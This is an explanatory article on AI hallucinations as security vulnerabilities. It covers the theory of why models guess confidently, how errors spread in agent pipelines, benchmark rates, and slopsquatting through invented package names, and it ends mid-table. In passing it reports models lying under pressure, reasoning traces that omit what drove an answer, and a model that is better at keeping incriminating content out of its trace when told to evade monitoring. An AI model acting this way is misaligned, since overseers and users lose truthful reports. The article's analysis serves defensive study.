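# AI Hallucinations as Security Vulnerabilities, and How Errors Accumulate in Automated Decisions

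## What is a hallucination, and when is an error a security vulnerability?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The surrounding software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training fits these probabilities to the patterns in a very large body of text. The same calculation produces both true and false sentences, and it does not include a step that checks them against the facts.

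These false sentences are called hallucinations. The US standards agency NIST prefers the word confabulation. The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats confabulation as a natural result of designing models to predict the next word, which often produces accurate text but sometimes doesn't.

### From text to action

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps before they answer. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and each new line depends on the lines before it. A mistake early in the trace can therefore serve as a premise for everything after it. A trace can also mislead its reader. NIST points out that models sometimes lay out logical steps towards a wrong answer, and that this "confabulated logic" may lead people to trust the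 answer more than they should.

On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model with access to tools, so its output can run commands, fetch files or change records. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the values to use. Ordinary software reads the call, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to update the bank details of a supplier, Norwell Paper, from an attached letter. The agent might call one tool to open the letter, another to look up the supplier and a third to write the new account number into the company's records. The software that executes the third call can check that the number has the right format, but not whether it belongs to Norwell Paper.

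*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle formally. At step t the agent has a goal g and a belief state bₜ, its current picture of its surroundings. From these it forms a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), and turns the plan into an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). The agent then observes what the action changed, stores the result in memory, updates its belief state to bₜ₊₁ and starts again. A false belief is harmful here because bₜ affects both the plan and the action, and any error the update leaves uncorrected affects the next plan too. A person in a chat reads the false sentence and may doubt it, but an agent may take several actions before anyone reads anything.

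Companies often join such steps into a pipeline, where each step uses the output of the one before. For example, one agent reads incoming letters, another maintains the supplier records, and a payment program sends money to whatever account the records list.

### What counts as a hallucination

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers output that diverges from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the conversation. The word "hallucination" is still in common use, although NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters objected to it because it attributes a human trait to a machine.

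Researchers have never agreed on exactly what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies factual questions would call it correct. The paper proposes that evaluators declare in advance what counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one checkable claim in it is false by that standard.

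Their definition also applies easily to agents. In one of their examples, an agent is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes in its reasoning that it will click Submit, then makes a tool call for that nonexistent button. The web page is the standard of truth here, and the claim that it contains a Submit button is false. This error is mild because the click has no effect. An invented web address can be more dangerous because anyone can register it, whereas only the company that runs the page can add the missing button.

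The other disputed element is whether a hallucination must be stated with confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues argue that a model which answers "I don't know", or marks its answer as a guess, is not hallucinating, because the reader has a cue to check. This argument is sound for a human reader but less reassuring in a pipeline, where a model may write that an account number is probably right and then pass the number to a tool call that has no field for the doubt.

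Despite these disputes, the definitions share a core meaning of a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, for an error that persists however the question is rephrased. Three other failures look much the same from the outside but need different remedies.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether a model has beliefs in the human sense is an open question, so the benchmark uses the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. It tests the model with a neutral question about a fact, then with a situation that rewards a false answer, and compares the two responses. An answer that is wrong in both settings counts as an inaccuracy, while one that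 changes under pressure counts as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are dated, but they show that making a model more accurate need not make it more honest.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was correct when the training data ended but wrong by the end of 2024, because Paris had since hosted the Games. *HalluLens* contrasts this with a model that describes a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed as well known for its collection of novels. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the Tokyo answer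 could also count as a hallucination if the evaluator chose the present-day world as the standard. The narrower definition in *HalluLens* is more helpful in practice because newer data corrects an outdated fact, while any amount of new data about real bookstores may not stop a model from inventing one.

An agent can misread an instruction and do the wrong task without getting any facts wrong. If the clerk asks for a change to Norwell Paper's postal address and the agent changes its bank details, every statement the agent makes about the supplier may still be true. Liu and colleagues classify this as an instruction-following error, separately from hallucination. They also separate planning errors, in which the agent has the facts right but chooses a bad action. Other definitions of hallucination are broader. NIST's includes output that diverges from the prompt, and Lin and colleagues count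 a misunderstood goal as one kind of agent hallucination. A broad definition is convenient for a survey, but it makes "hallucination" nearly a synonym for "agent error", so the word no longer helps anyone find the cause.

### When an error is a vulnerability

Security engineers use "vulnerability" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can mean any weak point. The CVE Program, an international effort that assigns catalogue numbers to publicly known software flaws, sets three conditions in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A product must have a weakness, someone must be able to exploit it, and the exploitation must harm confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) or availability (someone stops a system from working). The rules add that behaviour without a security impact should not count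 as a vulnerability.

A wrong answer alone is not a vulnerability. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, it has made an error, but an outsider gains nothing from it. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A model's tendency to invent web addresses fits that definition. It becomes a vulnerability through the system around the model, for instance when an agent opens whatever address the model produces and trusts what it finds there.

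Even a true vulnerability does harm only if someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* builds its measure of risk on the same elements, treating risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. The guide also notes that vulnerabilities can lie in the way an organisation does business, as well as in its computers. A company that changes a supplier's account number without telephoning the supplier has this kind of vulnerability whether or not it uses AI.

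Official definitions of a vulnerability differ on whether it requires an attacker. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, guidance from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a feature that lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* collects definitions from many government documents, and several are broader. One covers a weakness that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", resulting in a security incident. If an agent ruins a database without anyone prompting it to, that is an accident under CERT/CC's definition, but under the broader one the agent's error may have triggered a vulnerability.

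### Three routes from error to harm

The request to update Norwell Paper's bank details can go wrong in three ways. Each starts with a false statement by a model, but they differ in who has to act before anyone loses money.

**An outsider prepares for a predictable error.** The agent has instructions to confirm new bank details on the supplier's website. The clerk's message contains no web address, so the model generates one that looks right but does not belong to Norwell Paper. At first nobody owns the address, and the agent reports that the page will not load. Then someone who has noticed that models produce this address registers it and puts up a page with their own account number. On its next visit, the agent takes this page as confirmation, and the company pays the thief, who never accessed the company's network or the model.

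This route requires a model to repeat the same invention, not just to be wrong often, because an outsider can't otherwise prepare for it. Kim and colleagues treat an error as persistent if every rephrasing of a question fails to bring out the right answer, but a model could meet that test with a different invention each time. The best-documented example of this route is slopsquatting, the registration of software package names that models invent.

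This differs from older kinds of fraud and from prompt injection because the model, not the attacker, supplies the falsehood. The attacker only has to make it come true. A thief who forges the letter from Norwell Paper deceives the agent without any hallucination, since the agent accurately reports what the letter contains. Prompt injection does not depend on hallucination either. NIST uses that term for attacks that alter a model's input to make the system behave in unintended ways, for instance through commands hidden in a document that the agent will read.

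**The error becomes a flaw in a product.** A few months earlier, a developer asked a model to write the program that stores supplier records. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that the company's login system already checks who may edit bank details, but the system checks only that a user has a password. Relying on this false statement, the model left the permission check out of the code. The developer did not notice, and the program went into service. Now anyone with an account, such as a temporary worker or a supplier with access to its own invoices, can redirect payments meant for any supplier on the list.

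The program now lacks a permission check, a flaw that every definition above counts as a vulnerability and that human programmers have been introducing for decades. An attacker can exploit it without running the model again or knowing that a model was ever involved. If the developer sells the program to other companies, the flaw can receive a CVE number like any other. The CVE Program forbids those who assign the numbers from basing their decision on the type of technology alone, and it lists artificial intelligence as an example.

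**The error causes a wrong action with no attacker present.** This time the letter is genuine, the agent uses no invented address and the records program has no flaw. But the company buys from two unrelated firms, Norwell Paper and Norwell Packaging. The agent finds both in the records, states that they are the same business under an old and a new name, and writes the new account number into both entries. A second agent, which prepares the monthly payments, relies only on the records, so it pays Norwell Packaging's invoices into Norwell Paper's account. The first person to notice may be a bookkeeper at Norwell Packaging who sees that its invoices are overdue.

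Whether this last case belongs to security depends on whether one uses CERT/CC's definition or the wider ones that NIST records. Security engineers would recognise the damage as a loss of integrity, because the records now contain something false that no authorised person decided to put there. NIST lists confabulation among technical malfunctions and information security among the risks of misuse. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents, similarly separates threats that stem from flaws within the agent from those that an outside adversary initiates, and adds a third class for threats that arise as the agent interacts with its surroundings. The mistaken merger of the two Norwells began as a flaw within the agent. The registered web address does not fit neatly into either of the first two classes, since it combines the agent's error with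 an adversary's page.

The routes also call for different safeguards. A phone call to each affected supplier, using the number already on file, would have exposed both the thief's account and the merged records before any money moved. It would not have helped with the missing permission check, because a person who exploits that flaw changes the record directly and bypasses the procedure that includes the call.

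## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence, and does longer reasoning help?

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to answer questions and follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the most discussed explanation of confident falsehoods, argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every training document were true, and that post-training then rewards the model for guessing when it should admit ignorance.

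The first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a question to DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, asking for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. An outsider could not prepare to exploit an invented answer that changes each time, but this is a clear case of a model stating falsehoods with confidence, since it had explicit permission not to answer.

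### How pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues use a reduction, a standard computer science technique for showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. They show that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

They divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test if one reads its probabilities as verdicts: a string counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items the model misjudges, and err is the probability that it writes an error when it generates text, then

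err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

A model that misjudges 10% of the test items will therefore write errors about 20% of the time, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated by comparing how often strings above the threshold occur in the training data with how often the model writes them.

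The proof splits 2·err_iiv into two failure rates, since each half of the test has equal weight. The first is the share of errors to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Each of these strings has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model must generate them at least as often as their share of E. The second is the share of training text to which the model assigns a probability below the threshold. The model generates below-threshold text as often as it occurs in the training data, to within δ. Valid strings make up at most |V|/|E| of this output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

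The bound means little when δ is large, as it is for some models. For example, a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a very poor model of its training text. Pretraining should keep δ small because it minimises a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to real text. δ equals the slope of that loss as the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down. If δ were not close to zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and ordinary training should find it.

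### Facts that appear once

Some errors come from facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules that a model can learn from examples, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model can't work out the date if it wasn't in the training data.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With probability of at least 99%,

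err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose that 20% of a hundred million birthday examples are singletons. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A calibrated base model would then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The bound is also nearly tight, because the paper describes an algorithm whose error rate is hardly above sr.

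Models may well remember facts they have seen only once. These singletons matter because they indicate how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's notebook contains many species recorded only once, many more species are probably still unrecorded, and the share of all sightings that are of these species estimates the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, a collection in which many people's birthdays appear only once probably omits many other people's birthdays.

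*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had already given a lower bound of this kind, but for a model that receives no question and cannot express uncertainty. The later paper covers models that receive questions and can express uncertainty.

Missing facts are only one source of error. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes words as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes a reasoning trace, spells out the word and counts one D, but spelling out a word can't supply a missing fact such as Kalai's birthday.

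### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers tune models for benchmarks, the public tests used to compare models, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Under that rule, a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know," however unlikely it is to be right. For example, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know."

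They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing some hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that many benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers. These graders tend to favour long answers and to accept fluent ones with subtle mistakes, so a bluff can earn the full point even when it is wrong.

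The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

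| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does in practice. A wrong account number does a company more harm than a wrong birthday, so the agent that maintains Norwell Paper's records should work with a very high t. Kalai and colleagues consider such tailored penalties impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the question states them. Hallucination researchers already penalise wrong answers in specialised tests, but Kalai and colleagues object that the famous benchmarks still reward guessing.

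### Objections to this account

The account is a mathematical analysis of training objectives and scoring rules. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper. It identifies two contributing factors, that models lack a fact and that training rewards them for answering anyway, but doesn't measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and proposes an experiment to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest response differs between the two. Better scoring can correct a bad incentive, whereas a missing fact calls for more data or a search tool.

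Other researchers attribute part of the problem to a different part of post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they like. Raters demonstrably prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to endorse a user's false belief even if no benchmark penalised "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues' proposal would not change that incentive.

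Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. That proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a true function, so answering "I don't know" seems to count as hallucination too. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer only from a database and a calculator and decline everything else. Such a system would be of limited use, but it shows that the disagreement is mostly about whether a model is allowed to abstain.

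The theory's definitions also have drawbacks. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the 2023 framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia. That would include a true statement the model had worked out itself. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting E be any set of errors, but it counts a biography with one wrong date as one error, the same as a biography that is wrong throughout.

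None of this undermines the bound, which is a theorem about calibrated base models. The claim about benchmarks is weaker because it concerns what developers do and how much that matters, which a theorem can't settle. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, offer some support. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but the match got worse after reinforcement learning. This shows that post-training can damage calibration, though not that right-or-wrong grading was the reason.

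### When a model defends its first answer

A model is also more likely to go wrong when it answers first and explains afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually committed to an answer in their first word, before any reasoning. When the answer was wrong, they justified it, sometimes with a false factorisation. When asked in a new conversation whether the false claim alone was correct, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

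These models had the knowledge to avoid the false claims, but made them because the claims fit what they had already written. The same effect over the many steps of a long task is called self-conditioning. The models in this experiment are now very old, and reasoning models write the trace before the answer. That should remove the particular problem of having to justify an answer already given in the first word, but a false statement can still enter the trace.

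*Thinking to Recall* (2026) tests whether recalling false facts during reasoning leads models to wrong answers. The researchers sampled 100 reasoning traces for each factual question, extracted the facts the model recalled in each trace, and had another model check them with a search engine. Traces that contained a false fact led to a correct answer substantially less often. Hard questions could produce this pattern because they make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. For this comparison, they used only questions with at least ten clean traces and ten flawed ones, and excluded any that the model always or never got right. They conclude that hallucinations in the reasoning make hallucinations in the answer more likely. Comparing traces for the same question rules out differences in question difficulty, but some other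 problem in a trace may have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

The same work also reports that recalling true related facts during reasoning can help a model reach an answer it would otherwise miss, much as a person may remember an actor's name by first listing their films. So besides helping with tasks like counting letters, reasoning can recover facts that the model has stored but does not produce at once.

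Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model doesn't have. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning users can switch on and off, on trivia questions. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also overturned some right ones. The paper's explanation is that when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking adds no new evidence and may lead it to confuse one person or thing with another or to elaborate on unsupported associations.

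In mathematics, a contradiction or a failed calculation can lead a model to revise its reasoning, but factual questions offer fewer such signals. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that take a claim for granted, some true and some false. With reasoning, models were 2–11% more accurate on average. They also judged claims simply true or false more often, which made them do worse on partly true claims, and their answers sounded more confident and persuasive whether the claim was true or false. They seemed less likely to retract an unsupported fact once it was in the reasoning trace than models are in mathematics or logic.

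The researchers also read a sample of 30 failures for each model at each level of presupposition. In 57% of these failures, the model had expressed uncertainty somewhere in its reasoning. In a pipeline, that uncertainty may stay in the reasoning trace and never reach the next step.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Much of the suspicion that reasoning models hallucinate more comes from figures OpenAI published in April 2025, in the system card (safety report) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for the older reasoning model o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. Because all three were reasoning models, the comparison could not show how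 reasoning itself affects hallucination.

*PhantomBench* (2026) compared reasoning models with ones that answer directly, using prompts about things that do not exist. The reasoning models were better at abstaining when a prompt asked whether the thing exists, but they failed substantially more often on the other types of prompt and hallucinated more overall. However, letting a model reason for longer did not increase its hallucination rate. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, although at the higher settings it often ran out of space before finishing.

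Training is a likelier explanation than longer traces, which should have made the rate rise with the reasoning budget. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain and pushes them to answer even unanswerable questions. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument if the rewards came from right-or-wrong grading. The survey also describes evidence that models trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning could hallucinate less, while models that went through only one of these stages tended to hallucinate more.

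In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific change improved a model's reasoning but reduced its factual reliability. The trade-off may still exist, but the experiments don't establish that reasoning itself makes models hallucinate more.

### Rates in 2026

There is no single current hallucination rate, because each test counts something different. The cleanest comparison of the same model with and without reasoning comes from *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial worlds whose true state the evaluators know. On its grid-based test, reasoning changed hallucination rates by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 4.8% without reasoning and 4.8–5.0% with it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 7.2% without reasoning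 and 7.7–8.1% with it. On questions about causes, however, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25% at every setting. Both models have since had successors, and questions about a grid world are very different from questions about a supplier.

Scores on general-knowledge tests depend heavily on how evaluators treat abstention. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the firm introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and answers 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting.

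The same benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. A model with little knowledge can still abstain reliably, which fits Kalai and colleagues' view that abstaining depends more on training than on ability.

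Fable 5.2 looks quite different by this measure. Its net score is 67, on a scale where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. That would mean it guesses wrongly on more than half the questions it can't answer. A user who asks it a random question from this test would get a false answer only about 12% of the time, because it knows most of the answers. But someone looking for false answers will find them more often by asking about things it doesn't know.

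More reasoning does not seem to hurt Fable 5.2 here. Between the third-highest reasoning setting and the highest, its accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so the share of wrong answers probably stays about the same or falls slightly. Artificial Analysis does not list Fable 5.2 without reasoning among these leading results, so we cannot tell from them what turning reasoning off would do.

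Developers' reports describe the same tradeoff between answering and abstaining. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more cautious. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, it answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions in a multilingual test of facts and was wrong on 12.1%. It also rejected the false premise in 80% of questions that contained one.

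OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on real conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult and that error rates on them are a poor guide to ordinary use. They are well suited to testing whether a new model repeats an old model's fabrications, which matters for security.

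### Irrelevant text

An agent reads a lot of text unrelated to its task, such as old emails, advertisements and web page footers. Several groups have found that irrelevant text can make reasoning models less accurate. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added short unrelated sentences to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, which made wrong answers several times as likely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues added distracting details to very simple counting questions and varied how long the models reasoned. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better, but they tended to apply the solution to a familiar problem when the question merely resembled it.

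So the effect differed between model families even in 2025, and it may not be as large in current models. The closest recent figure is for indirect prompt injections. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of them in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This is no evidence that a model can ignore irrelevant facts. A model can learn to ignore commands from an untrusted source, but an irrelevant fact contains no command, so the model has to judge whether it matters to the task.

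### What a trace leaves out

An agent's reasoning trace may not include everything that influenced its answer, so reading it after a serious mistake may not reveal the cause.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured the answer, and others were hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its reasoning trace. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those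 that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The design works because the researchers planted the cause themselves and could see its effect without relying on the model's explanation. However, the hints were artificial, and a model could often answer the questions without writing much down. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the trace has to contain more of the actual reasoning. Both models are also well over a year old, but newer ones do not clearly disclose more. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

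For an investigator, an incomplete trace can be worse than none because it suggests a plausible wrong cause. Suppose the agent that merged Norwell Paper and Norwell Packaging wrote in its trace that the two firms have similar names and the same kind of customers. The real cause might have been an old email in the agent's input that used the wrong name for one of them. An engineer who believed the trace would add a rule about similar names and leave the email in place, where it could cause another mistake. To test whether the email was the cause, the engineer could repeat the run several times with it and several times without it, much as Chen and colleagues did with their hints. That is possible only if the company has kept a copy of everything the agent read, as well as what it wrote.

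## How does an invented package name become a route for malware?

Most programmers build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for common tasks such as reading a spreadsheet or drawing a chart. Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, a public package registry, and JavaScript programmers get theirs from another called npm. To add a package, a programmer types an install command with the package's name. A program called a package manager then looks up the name in the registry and downloads whatever package has that name, along with any others it depends on.

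Only the name connects the programmer's request to the code that arrives, and registries assign names first come, first served. Anyone with an email address can publish under an unclaimed name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new publisher's uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Installing a package can run code its publisher chose, so malware may do its damage before the programmer uses the package.

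Language models often include install commands in the code they write, and some of the packages they name do not exist. If nobody has registered the name, the mistake does little harm because the command fails and the developer looks for something else. Once an attacker has published malware under that name, the same command installs it, and the developer may take the successful install as a sign that the package is genuine. This attack, called slopsquatting, does not require the attacker to contact the victim or tamper with the model. It resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages, except that the mistake comes from the model rather than the person typing.

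The danger depends on how often models invent package names and how often they repeat the same ones, because an attacker can prepare only for a name that recurs.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of both in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which the USENIX Security conference published in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were questions programmers had asked on Stack Overflow. The rest were tasks a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

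It is hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs, because the name in the import line that loads a package can differ from its name in the registry. The Python package beautifulsoup4, for example, is imported as bs4. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of answers. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and they gave the model the original task again and asked which packages the task would require. They then checked every name against lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

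The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist, including 205,474 distinct invented names. The rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These figures are lower bounds because the method counts an invented name as real if someone had already registered it.

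To test whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, in none for 39%, and in exactly one for about 3%. The test covered only four models and only Python, but enough names came back every time for an attacker to exploit.

When the researchers restricted the models to their more likely tokens, the rate of invention rose slightly, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely output rather than an unlucky random draw. Unlike the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 guessed differently each time, package names follow conventions, such as joining the name of a tool to the name of a task. A model that follows these conventions will probably produce the same plausible name each time.

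Few of the invented Python names closely resembled real ones. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed from the nearest one by six or more. Real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the invented names, so the model had apparently mixed up the two languages. Just 0.17% were Python packages that had once existed but no longer did.

### Attempts to stop the inventions

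Spracklen and colleagues consider checking suggested package names against the registry an ineffective defence, because an attacker can register an invented name, which then passes the check. They instead tried to keep two small open models from inventing names.

The researchers' first method searched a database built from 20,000 popular packages and added the five most relevant entries to the prompt. In the second, the model judged whether each package it had suggested was valid and, if not, tried again up to five times. The third retrained the model on valid answers from the main experiment, after the researchers had removed every invented name.

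| Method | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Real packages added to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Model checks its own suggestions | 13.04% | 25.51% |
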